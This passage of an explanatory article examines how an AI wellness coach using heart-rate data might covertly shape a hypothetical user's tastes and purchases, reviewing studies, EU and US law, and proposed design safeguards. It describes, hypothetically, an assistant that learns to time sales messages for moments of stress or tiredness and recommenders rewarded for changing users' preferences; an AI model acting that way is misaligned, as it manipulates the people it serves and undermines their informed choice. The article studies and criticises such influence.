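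People in this experiment therefore underestimated the biased algorithm's influence compared with the accurate one's, though they may have noticed some of it. The experiment covered a few hundred quick judgements about faces and dots, so it illustrates how gradual change can escape notice but doesn't establish that an assistant changes people's tastes over months.

A user's memory of their earlier preferences or opinions may shift too. At the end of the writing experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they had thought about social media beforehand. Their answers also leaned towards the view the tool favoured, by about 14% of a standard deviation. If Ruth's liking for choir fell from 6 out of 7 to 5 over the winter, she might remember the 6 as a 5.5 and notice only half of the change.

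### When the score replaces the feeling

Ruth's one independent source of information is how she feels. But people can show automation bias, giving too much weight to a machine's output and too little to evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of this in work such as medical diagnosis. *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* (2022) reports a related effect with emotions. When software gave a slanted estimate of how people in videos felt, the estimate overrode viewers' own impressions. Those viewers were judging strangers, so the result may not apply to Ruth's judgement of her own feelings.

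For *The More You Give the Wearable, the More It Gives You*, Ibrahim, Beaumont and Strohacker (2026) interviewed 17 regular exercisers about this. All had worn a Whoop band or an Oura ring for at least three months. These devices use heart-rate variability to calculate a daily score for recovery or readiness to exercise. The interviews were held between December 2022 and March 2023, before either company's chat assistant was in wide use, so they concern these scores rather than conversations with an assistant.

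The researchers conclude that a wearable's score sometimes overrode people's own sense of well-being. Sean, who wore a Whoop band, said a red score would make him think he must be ill, although he knew that red only meant below-average recovery. Michelle felt that she had failed if her Oura score was below 80. Brian used to check his score first thing in the morning and became anxious about it. He began to put off looking because a low score affected how well he thought he had recovered.

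Others described the opposite. Misty felt more in tune with her body, and Brad said he now knew how he felt without wearing the device. Several liked having a score that confirmed what they already felt. This match between score and feeling is hard to interpret, because if someone sees a score of 82 before noticing how they feel that morning, the score may influence how they feel.

The people interviewed were mostly white, well educated and regular exercisers, and the researchers didn't measure what they did after seeing a score. The interviews also rely on people's explanations of their own reactions, which Nisbett and Wilson give reason to doubt. The experiments with sham sleep scores are better evidence of cause, and the effect was clearest in people with insomnia. If Ruth waited as Brian does, she would at least have two separate observations. Naaman takes a similar precaution by writing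 down his own thoughts before he turns to AI.

### A coin toss every morning

Ruth could also run an experiment on herself. Each morning she tosses a coin to decide whether the assistant is on or off that day, and she records an outcome, such as how long she sleeps that night. After enough days, she compares the average for days with the assistant on to the average for days with it off.

Suppose the assistant changes her sleep by 0.3 standard deviations. If her nights typically vary by an hour, that is 18 minutes. She wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of days she needs in each condition is roughly:

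$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}=\frac{15.7}{0.3^2}\approx 174$$

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. To detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, she needs 174 days with the assistant and 174 without it, which is almost a year. An effect of 0.5 would take about 63 days in each condition, or four months in total. If she stopped after 30 days in total, she would have only about a 13% chance of detecting the smaller effect. Choir meets once a week, so testing for an effect of 0.3 on her Tuesdays would take more than six years.

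The formula also assumes that each day's effect ends that day. Half of any effect might instead carry over to the next day, half of that to the day after, and so on. Randomly switching the assistant on or off each day would then measure only the same-day effect, because days with and without it would carry over the same amount on average from earlier days. An assistant that changed her sleep by 0.3 standard deviations when left on would show a difference of only 0.15. Detecting that would take four times as many days, about 700 in each condition.

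Ruth could switch by the week instead, so that the effect has time to build up, but then correlation between days becomes a problem. Bad nights tend to come in runs, perhaps because of a cold or a deadline. A daily coin toss usually splits a run between the two conditions. Weekly switching can put the whole run in one of them, so seven nights in a row provide less information than seven unrelated ones. If the correlation between one night and the next is 0.3, she would need about 293 days in each condition, or more than a year and a half in total. She would need still longer if she discarded the first days of each week, when the previous week's effect was still fading.

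Neither plan would detect a lasting change in what she wants. If the assistant has already made her like singing less, she will also like it less on days when the assistant is off, and the two averages will match. She also knows when the assistant is on, so her expectations alone could produce a difference. A company could avoid that problem by leaving the messages on and secretly withholding her pulse data on random days. It could also pool data from many users, but the result would describe the average user and might not apply to her.

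### When is unnoticed influence manipulation?

Influence can escape notice without being wrong. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, review earlier definitions of manipulation and find that they depend on four things, which the paper calls axes. Each one raises a different question about Ruth's evening:

| Axis | Question about the evening suggestion | Why it is hard to answer |
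|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Does the system score higher if she stays in? | A system may have an incentive and never act on it |
| Intent | Would it stop sending the message if the message stopped working? | Researchers have no agreed test for whether a system plans |
| Covertness | Does she know how her pulse affected the message? | She may know about the sensor but not about the learned rule |
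| Harm | Is she worse off than she would have been without the message? | She slept well and missed choir |

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when its behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning about how an action serves its objective. They don't claim that the system has a mind. They use this definition to separate a steady pattern from an accident, such as a harmful message that a learning system tries once at random.

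They consider covertness the axis most likely to be essential. A person who doesn't know about an influence can't consent to it and may fail to resist it. On their account, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The claim about coercion seems too broad, since Ruth could see through a flattering message, resent it and still go to choir without having been coerced. Asking users whether they noticed the influence is also a poor test of covertness, since they may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

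Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more narrowly, as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Under this definition, the reason for the timing matters. An assistant might suggest a quiet evening when Ruth is tired because tired people benefit from rest, or because they are easier to talk out of things, and she would receive the same message at the same time in either case.

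A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the term "hypernudge" for nudges that software continually adjusts to each person as new data arrive. Anyone in the canteen can see where the fruit is, but nobody else sees Ruth's messages, and the rule for choosing them may be different next week.

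A defender of these assistants can reply that much good design works unnoticed. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donation forms, where making donation the default greatly increases registrations. Many people consider that beneficial, though others object that it bypasses deliberation. A person may also ask to be influenced, for instance by a recommender that gets them to study more mathematics. Users can also welcome adaptation. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found, in a test with 34 people, that satisfaction, trust and comfort rose as an assistant that did not use bodily signals adapted over several sessions.

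This reply applies to much of what Ruth's assistant does. She wanted to sleep better, the message included a reason, and she could ignore it. She doesn't need to understand the calculation behind it any more than she needs to understand how her watch detects a pulse. If the assistant would also encourage her to go out on evenings when singing would do her good, calling the suggestion manipulation would be an exaggeration.

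But Ruth asked only for help with sleep. She didn't consent to losing interest in choir, or to messages timed for when she is least able to refuse. If the assistant is rewarded for a low evening heart rate and has learned that she gives in when tired, its friendly wording hides what she would most want to know. There is then a strong case for calling it manipulation, even if she never complains. To find out whether her assistant works this way, Ruth would need to know what it is rewarded for and what it has learned about her, and the message on her phone includes neither.

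## What can a user find out, refuse or contest by law?

Ruth could ask the company what it rewards the assistant for and what the software has recorded about her. Whether the company has to answer depends on where she lives and how the law classifies what the assistant did.

Suppose Ruth lives in Ireland and subscribes to a coaching app. One evening her watch records a raised heart rate, and the app labels her "stressed". The company also sells relaxation recordings for €39, and its software has learned that she is more likely to buy when she has this label, so it waits for the label before sending her a message: "Long day? Deep Rest could help you switch off." She buys the recordings. The message doesn't mention her pulse or the reason for the timing.

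### A ban with a high threshold

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, and its original bans have applied since February 2025. One covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they distort behaviour and make significant harm likely. Distorting behaviour means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. The ban can apply even if the company didn't intend to distort behaviour.

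Ruth could argue that timing an offer by a hidden reading is a manipulative technique. She would struggle to show that the timing changed her decision, because she might have bought the recordings on a calm evening too. The company could test this by sending the offer at random times, but she can't. Even if she proved that it did, spending €39 on recordings she may enjoy is hardly significant harm. She would have a stronger case if the assistant had sold her something every few days for a year, or had talked her out of seeing a doctor.

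Another ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability, with the same conditions about behaviour and harm. The vulnerability has to come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so having a stressful day does not qualify.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* advises reading the bans narrowly, partly because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the guidelines, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot that could manipulate its users should build in safeguards, user controls and information before releasing it.

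Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces it. The authority can demand the company's internal records, which Ruth can't do, so she doesn't have to prove her case alone.

### Is stress an emotion?

The Act also bans AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would probably apply if Ruth's employer gave her the watch and used it to infer her mood at her desk, but it doesn't protect her as a customer. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the example of a call centre, where the ban covers inferring the workers' emotions but not the callers'.

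Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but regulated. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definitions. An emotion recognition system is one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include data about physiological characteristics as well as faces and fingerprints. Heart rate therefore appears to count as biometric data.

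The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) include an example similar to Ruth's. In it, a smartwatch that infers moods such as sadness or boredom from heart rate or voice, and suggests ways to feel better, counts as emotion recognition and therefore falls into the Act's high-risk category, even if only the wearer sees the result.

But the Act's definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and stress is close to the boundary. The assistant in the earlier example inferred that Ruth was "probably tired and tense". Tiredness is outside the definition, but tension is probably inside it. A company could rename its stress score "strain" or "low recovery" and call it a measure of the body, but the draft guidelines favour a wide reading of "emotions" and warn against avoiding the rule by referring to attitudes instead. The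 company also uses the label to predict when Ruth will buy, which counts against it because this looks like inferring an intention.

The definition has a larger gap because it covers only inferences from biometric data. An assistant that inferred stress from the wording of Ruth's messages, or from what she had bought that week, would probably fall outside it. According to the draft, language-based AI companions are not specifically classified as high-risk, though those that infer emotions from a voice may be. In Ahmed and colleagues' study of regretted social media sessions, a phone log predicted regret about as well as a watch did. A company that switched from the watch to the log would therefore avoid the rules on emotion recognition and might lose little accuracy.

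General-purpose chatbots raise a similar difficulty. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, under the draft guidance, providers who want to keep their multi-purpose systems out of the high-risk category are expected to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts. A chatbot that can read a pulse may escape the category if its maker consistently rules out using it to infer emotions.

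### A notice without a reason

A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It did not postpone the duty to tell people about emotion recognition, which is in Article 50 of the Act and has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. In December 2026, the position is as follows:

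| Rule in the AI Act | Status | Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Applies | Probably not met, because the harm is too small |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work or in education | Applies | Not met, because she is a customer |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | Applies since August 2026 | Probably applies, if "stressed" counts as an emotion |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | Probably will apply, on the same condition |

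For 16 months, companies must disclose emotion recognition but don't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, such as risk management, good-quality data and human oversight. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records a grace period for another right that Ruth might have wanted, the right to be told when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about her.

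Ruth would learn very little from the notice. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the company must tell people clearly that an emotion recognition system is operating, no later than their first exposure to it. The AI Act doesn't require the company to explain why it uses the system. One example in the guidelines is a pop-up before a computer game, telling players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. A line on the coaching app's welcome screen, such as "We estimate your mood from your heart rate", would probably be enough, and it would not have to mention the timing of offers.

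The duty to give the notice falls on the deployer, the person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority. In Ruth's case that appears to be the company. Under the guidelines, authority over a system means responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it operates in practice, and the company decided to use her readings to time its offers. The company could argue that Ruth is the one using the assistant, and that nobody owes her a notice because people who use AI for purely personal purposes don't count as deployers, but that argument looks weak. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* lists a wearable that infers mood among the systems whose deployers must inform people. It puts the maximum fine for breaking Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

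The Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Neither this notice nor the one about emotion recognition has to state the assistant's goal. That kind of disclosure weakened the chatbot's influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

### What an access request would return

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system outside the AI Act's bans can still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR governs the use of personal data and gives extra protection to health data, meaning data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal their health status. A single pulse reading may reveal almost nothing, but months of readings linked to sleep records and a stress label almost certainly count as health data. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the extra protection also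 covers data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly, so a stress label inferred from the readings can qualify as well as the readings themselves.

A company like this one generally needs explicit consent, given for a specific purpose, to use health data. If Ruth agreed to the use of her data for sleep advice, that consent doesn't cover using it to choose when to sell her something. This may be her best argument, because it doesn't depend on whether the timing worked or harmed her. She can withdraw her consent at any time. She can also object, without giving a reason, to direct marketing and the profiling behind it, and the company must then stop both.

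Ruth would make an access request to find out what happened. The company would have to send her a copy of her personal data and tell her what it uses them for and who receives them. The copy should include her heart-rate readings and the entry labelling her "stressed" at 20:31. If the company keeps a note that she buys more when stressed, or a copy of the text about her that it gave the language model, those are personal data too. It could withhold parts of them to protect trade secrets or other people's rights.

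Even with all of this, Ruth might not be able to tell how the message came about. The records might show the label at 20:31 and the message at 20:32, but not what she would have received if her pulse had been normal. A language model that processes the label together with her goals, the time and several earlier messages doesn't record how much each one affected its reply. The GDPR gives her a right to her data, but not a general right to an explanation of each reply.

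For some automated decisions, the law goes further. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. In 2025, the Court of Justice held that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A company might provide one by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is what Ruth wants to know about her pulse.

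However, this right applies mainly to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and an offer of €39 recordings probably has no such effect. European data protection authorities have advised that targeted advertising usually falls below this threshold but can reach it, for instance if the advertiser uses knowledge of people's vulnerabilities. Ruth could rely on that advice, but her case would be stronger if she were in debt and the assistant kept offering her loans. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but that right also requires a legal or similarly significant effect.

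### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

EU consumer law fits Ruth's case better than the AI Act's bans. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice can be unfair if it leads consumers to buy something they otherwise wouldn't have, and nobody has to prove significant harm. One factor is whether the seller knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the buyer's judgement. The company knew about Ruth's circumstances because it had measured them, but a court might decide that a raised pulse on one evening wasn't grave enough.

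On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace this directive. According to the law firm Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), the proposal would keep the general rules on unfair practices and add an explicit ban on "dark patterns", online designs that deceive or manipulate consumers. It would also extend to all traders a ban on targeted advertising based on sensitive personal data. That ban currently covers online platforms such as social networks, so it may not apply to a coaching app that sells its own recordings.

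This extension could settle Ruth's case, since the company used a health inference to time the coach's suggestion. But a court would first have to decide whether a suggestion in a private conversation is targeted advertising, especially if the company is recommending its own product. The Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* also describes planned safeguards against personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, especially those linked to age or other characteristics, whereas Ruth was vulnerable for an evening.

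If the assistant could buy things for her, further rules would apply. According to Jones Day, a business would have to ask consumers at first use whether they want to confirm every contract an AI agent proposes or only some, such as those above a certain price. Ruth could change her answer at any time. This would protect her from purchases she hadn't approved, but a well-timed message could still lead her to approve one.

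Consumers could also switch off "addictive" features, such as persistent prompts, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). Several members of the European Parliament want such features off by default. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt objects that a switch hidden in the settings puts all the responsibility on users, when the design is meant to undermine their choice. Her group wants recommendations to be non-personalised unless the user opts in. Ruth can't rely on any of this yet, because the Parliament and the member states haven't agreed on a text and there is no timetable.

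### If Ruth lived in Seattle

In the United States, the federal medical privacy law covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, but generally not a coaching app sold directly to the public. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, covers much of what the federal law leaves out. It protects information about a person's physical or mental health, including vital signs, bodily measurements and health information that an algorithm infers from other data. It would therefore protect a stress label inferred from Ruth's messages, as well as one inferred from her pulse. In this respect it is broader than the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition.

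A company needs consent to collect such information unless the consumer has requested a service that requires it. Reading Ruth's pulse may be necessary for the coaching she pays for, but using it to time a sale isn't. She can ask for her data and a list of the companies that received it, withdraw her consent, and demand deletion. She can also sue, which many state privacy laws don't allow, but she would have to show that the breach injured her business or property. The €39 might count as such an injury. The first lawsuit under this provision, filed against Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data collected through other companies' apps. The law doesn't entitle Ruth to an explanation of why she received a particular message.

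Several states have passed laws on neural data, but Ruth's readings would probably fall outside those of California, Colorado and Connecticut. Her watch measures blood flow in the wrist, although its stress score is meant to reflect the activity of nerves that help to control the heart. California protects information from measuring activity in the brain or nerves, but not information inferred from non-neural data. Colorado's definition also covers the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, but its law protects such data only if a company uses them, or intends to use them, for identification. Connecticut's definition covers only the central nervous system.

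The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide. It has brought cases over health apps, mostly because they shared data after promising not to. In 2021, it settled with Flo, a period-tracking app, over data Flo had shared with companies including Facebook and Google. In 2023, the prescription discount service GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing health data with advertisers. The online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million in a similar case that year.

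Ruth's company shared nothing, but the FTC could argue that it misled her by presenting a sales message as coaching, or that the practice was unfair. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. A small loss to many people can count as substantial, so the FTC could add up the €39 purchases of everyone the app had targeted. Ruth herself couldn't sue under this law.

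### The case against stricter rules

Supporters of the Omnibus wanted to simplify the AI Act and give companies more time to comply. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the smartwatch example in the draft guidelines will probably cause discussion in the wearable industry. The draft places a watch that shows its owner her mood in the same category as police body cameras used to detect aggression and cameras that scan concert crowds, on the grounds that inferring emotions is intrusive. Manufacturers could reply that the owner chose the watch and is the only person who sees the result. Strict rules could also deprive people of useful tools. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices mention an autistic person who uses emotion recognition for personal purposes.

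In the United States, part of the dispute is about who should make the rules. When the FTC extended its rule on health data breaches to more apps in 2024, two of its five commissioners dissented, arguing that the change exceeded the powers Congress had granted.

These objections are strong against heavy duties for every watch that displays a mood, but much weaker against requiring consent for using a health reading to time a sale. Requiring consent would not affect the sleep advice, and Ruth gains nothing from having the timing hidden from her.

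### Consent screens, off switches and deletion

Google promises not to use health and wellness data from its Health app for advertising, including Google Ads. Part of this promise is legally binding in the European Economic Area. To win approval for buying Fitbit in 2020, Google committed for ten years not to use health data from Fitbit and other wrist-worn devices of users there in its advertising business. In the United States, the FTC could treat a broken promise as deception.

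However, a promise about advertising might not cover Ruth's case, because the company may call it coaching when its coach recommends the company's own premium plan on a bad evening. A clearer promise would rule out using health data to decide when or how to sell anything, including the company's own products.

Most controls in these products let users manage data or messages, but not how the product influences them. Users of Google's coach can choose which sources to connect, hide its messages, or switch it off. Disconnecting a watch stops new readings, but doesn't alone remove the readings, labels or notes that the company already holds. In 2023, the privacy group noyb complained to three European regulators that Fitbit users could withdraw their consent to sending data abroad only by deleting their accounts, which also meant losing their exercise history.

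Whether deletion removes what the assistant has inferred depends on the kind of record. If Ruth asked for erasure under the GDPR, and the company had no legal ground for keeping her data, the result should be:

| What the company holds | Does it have to go? |
|---|---|
| Her heart-rate readings | Yes |
| The label "stressed" at 20:31 | Yes, because an inference about her is also personal data |
| A note that she buys more when stressed | Yes, for the same reason |
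| A rule learned from thousands of users that stressed people buy more | Usually not, unless it still contains personal data |

A "delete" button in an app may do less than this. Google's instructions for erasing Coach Notes, for example, cover details saved from conversations, and an empty notes screen doesn't show whether other inferences remain. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised in 2024 that a model trained on many users' data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it is insignificant.

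American regulators have sometimes also ordered companies to delete what they built from people's data. In 2021, the FTC required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos without proper consent. The following year, it ordered WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data collected from children without their parents' permission. Both orders followed FTC investigations. Without such an order, if Ruth deleted her account, the company could still use what it had learned from her and thousands of others to decide when to send the next customer an offer.

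## Which designs could limit the influence or make it visible?

Deleting data can't undo an assistant's influence on its user, so limiting that influence would take a different design. Researchers have proposed ways to show when bodily data shape a message, change how the system is rewarded for changing its user, collect better evidence of what the user wants, and measure influence across many people. Most of these ideas are supported by arguments or simulations.

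### A sign, a switch and a log

After their experiment with hidden heart data, Wei and colleagues proposed three features for assistants that adapt to bodily signals, but did not test them.

One design is a sign that stays on the screen while the assistant has access to bodily data and shows when the assistant uses that data to adapt a reply. The sign would name the data used ("heart rate used in this message") instead of displaying an uncertain guess about the user ("you seem stressed"). Users could tap it for more detail.

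One participant in the experiment knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". A sign on each message would help, but Ruth still wouldn't know what her coach would have sent without her pulse. If it used her pulse every evening, the sign would always be on and she might stop noticing it. The experiment also suggested that knowing about the sensing may not be enough to resist its influence.

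The team also proposed a mode without sensing that leaves the rest of the service available. Switching to it would remove both the bodily data and the instructions to act on them, and the switch would stay easy to access during a conversation. The instructions have to be removed too because a chatbot without data may still follow an instruction to infer the user's state, as it sometimes seemed to do in the team's preliminary test. For an assistant with a memory, the mode would also have to exclude notes such as "gives in when tired" that are based on earlier readings.

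The part of the experiment without sensing comes closest to testing this mode, but the researchers controlled the switch. Ruth would have to suspect a problem before using the mode, and the assistant could then use her phone log instead, which may reveal almost as much.

The remaining proposal is a log of which signals were available, when the model received them and which instructions were active. Ruth could use it to check that anything she had turned off was actually off. An app could also summarise it for her, for example by reporting that nine of the last ten suggestions to stay at home followed a high pulse reading. But she couldn't tell from the entries how a reading had changed a message.

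An auditor could learn more by running the same model many times on the same conversation, with and without the readings, and comparing the replies. This would require the full text and the exact version of the model, which is more than the log that Wei and colleagues describe contains. The comparison would show how the readings changed the wording, but not what effect this had on Ruth. The auditor would also have to trust that the company's log was complete. Keeping that log would create a detailed record of Ruth's body.

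### Penalising changes in taste

Other proposals change how a system is rewarded for influencing its user. Carroll and colleagues trained their simulated recommender on the three scores they had used to judge it, weighted equally. The scores measured how well recommendations matched users' tastes at the time, their original tastes and the tastes they would have had under random recommendations. This reduced the reward for content that appealed only to tastes the recommender had created.

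With this penalty, the value of the long-term recommender's choices, judged by users' original tastes, rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which was below the 5.71 achieved by the recommender that didn't plan ahead and had no penalty. A company would therefore have a commercial reason to refuse to use the penalty. The researchers trained the recommender to increase the other scores, so the gain in those scores shows that the penalty can work as intended, but not that real users would be better off.

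In the earlier example, ten videos earn 7.5 acceptances but are worth only 4.0 by Ruth's original tastes, while ten walks are worth 5.0 either way. If the original tastes have weight *w*, the assistant chooses walks only when

$$5.0+5.0\,w>7.5+4.0\,w,\quad\text{that is, when } w>2.5$$

With equal weights, the videos still score higher, at 11.5 to 10.0. Adding the score based on random recommendations would favour them further, because random suggestions would include videos on about half the evenings and so make Ruth fonder of them. A designer therefore has to choose both the weights and what counts as "natural" change.

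A company also can't observe users' tastes directly, so it would have to estimate them from logs. When Carroll and colleagues did this, their model estimated that the unpenalised recommender scored 1.28 by users' original tastes, but the true score was −0.08. The model still ranked the penalised recommender higher. The method could therefore help a company choose between two designs even if it underestimated the damage from each.

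### No credit for changing the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* describes a stricter approach. Designers mark part of the world, such as a person's tastes, as "delicate" if they can't say what it ought to be like and a system could easily do harm by deliberately changing it. The system then gets credit for the effects of its actions, except those that come about through a change in the delicate part.

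For Ruth, designers would score each plan by the taste she would have developed under some default, such as the system staying silent. Videos would then score lower than walks, so the system would suggest walks. The default can come from a policy that designers trust, a forecast of how tastes usually develop, or the user's present taste. Everitt and colleagues proposed a version of the last option, which rewards the system according to a frozen model of the user's preferences.

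The paper illustrates the idea with a program that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route beside a river. An ordinary program pushes the person into the river. A program with the path-specific objective scores the short route as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long one. If the person has already fallen in, it takes the short route.

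An assistant of this kind could therefore respond if Ruth came to like videos through a friend, but it would also respond to changes it had caused by accident. If a few stray suggestions made her prefer videos, the assistant would start from that taste and keep suggesting them, like the system that planned only one evening ahead. According to the paper, removing a system's reason to change people protects them only if its ordinary behaviour doesn't change them for the worse. In the paper's simulation, even random recommendations shifted users' tastes somewhat.

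The score is also hard to estimate. To find out how ten videos would score if Ruth's taste stayed the same, an experimenter would have to show her the videos without letting them affect her taste. Experiments alone can measure only effects within a single step, so designers have to rely on simulated users or further assumptions for the rest.

### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that assistants will change people and proposes a limit on how much. It compares a person's expected preferences under the assistant's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀:

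$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t\le B,\qquad \Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for every } t$$

θ<sub>*t*</sub> is the person's preferences at time *t*, and *d* is a measure of distance. The sum of all the gaps must not exceed a budget, *B*, and no single gap may exceed the cap, δ<sub>max</sub>. The paper does not specify the distance measure, the baseline or either limit, and it reports no test.

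For Ruth, let θ be her chance of accepting a video and *d* the ordinary difference between two numbers, with a budget of 1.0 and a cap of 0.2. The sum runs from before the first suggestion to after the tenth, so it has 11 terms. If the baseline is ten walks, her chance stays at 0.4. Ten videos produce gaps of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, followed by six of 0.5. The gaps total 4.0, and the plan breaks both limits.

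Other baselines reverse the result:

| Baseline | Ten videos: largest gap, total | Ten walks: largest gap, total | Plan within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks every evening | 0.5, 4.0 | 0, 0 | Walks |
| Videos every other evening, starting with the first | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.5, 3.0 | Videos |
| Videos every evening | 0, 0 | 0.5, 4.0 | Videos |

A company that used its previous product as the baseline could therefore keep promoting videos, but the rule would forbid it from switching to promoting walks. Doing nothing isn't always the right baseline either. *Constructive Alignment* points out that someone's existing behaviour may involve addiction, and that in education the fair comparison may be with a human tutor.

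The paper describes the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance from the baseline at each moment, so even a change of 0.01 an evening would reach the cap after 20 evenings. The budget counts a lasting change again at every step. With walks as the baseline, one video on the first evening therefore uses the whole budget of 1.0, while one on the tenth uses 0.1.

The use of averages is a more serious problem. Suppose the assistant has many users like Ruth and shows videos every evening to a randomly chosen quarter of them. The average gap across all users never exceeds 0.125 and the total is 1.0, so the policy passes both tests. Yet it has changed each person in that quarter as much as the forbidden plan would have changed Ruth. Applying the limits to each person instead of the average would fix this, but it would require a good estimate of each person's preferences.

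### Asking later, and asking about change

All these limits depend on knowing what people want, and a thumbs-up immediately after a message is poor evidence of that. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension that asked people to rate a conversation with a chatbot, then prompted them to reconsider when a related email arrived. For example, a booking confirmation could prompt someone who had asked about travel to reconsider. The extension used no bodily signals and didn't change the chatbot.

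Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Between the two ratings, trust changed for 40 conversations and fell for 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. If Ruth were asked on Thursday, she could take into account the choir practice she missed on Tuesday, which her thumbs-up on Wednesday morning might not reflect.

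This is weak evidence that later ratings differ systematically from early ones. The change in trust was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045), and changes in the other four reported qualities were not significant. Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations. Hindsight may have affected the second ratings, and the questions made at least one participant more critical of chatbots.

A longer delay before the rating reveals more consequences but also gives the assistant more time to change the person who judges them. A rating after two days could catch bad advice, but after a year it might only confirm that the assistant had changed what the user approves of. Ruth, for example, would approve of the videos after watching them for ten evenings. Another rule proposed in *Constructive Alignment*, that people must still endorse the result when they look back at the end, has the same problem.

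Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose asking people which preferences they want to have. Ruth may enjoy late videos and wish she didn't, or dislike running and wish she liked it. She may also care how her preferences change, and welcome a change that comes from trying something new but not one caused by well-timed messages. Ashton and Franklin criticise both the penalty and the path-specific objective for ignoring these wishes, since some people welcome the changes these methods discourage.

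Their ideal system would predict how a recommendation might change a user's preferences and ask permission before making it, much as a film classification warns viewers before they watch. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If Ruth's assistant had inferred that she preferred to stay in on Tuesdays, she could reply that she had just been tired.

Asking permission for each suggestion wouldn't work well for gradual change, because a single video has so little effect. The assistant would have to ask about the combined effect of many suggestions: "Watching videos most evenings may make you want more of them. Is that all right?" But nobody can yet predict such effects reliably for an individual user.

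Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could also change what people want to want, and then honestly obtain their permission. They argue that these wishes are more stable than everyday preferences, though an event such as a chronic illness can change them. It is unknown how easily a recommender could change them. Ruth could write down her wishes before she started using the assistant. This would protect them from its influence, but it could also hold her to goals she later outgrew for good reasons. Their paper makes an argument and reports no test on people.

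### Random pauses across many users

A company could measure how much adaptation influences users without first deciding which of their preferences count. During randomly chosen periods, the assistant would keep sending messages but wouldn't receive the user's bodily data or the instructions to adapt to that data. The company would compare what people did, and how they felt, in periods with and without adaptation. If users agreed to this in advance but didn't know when adaptation was paused, their expectations would affect both conditions equally.

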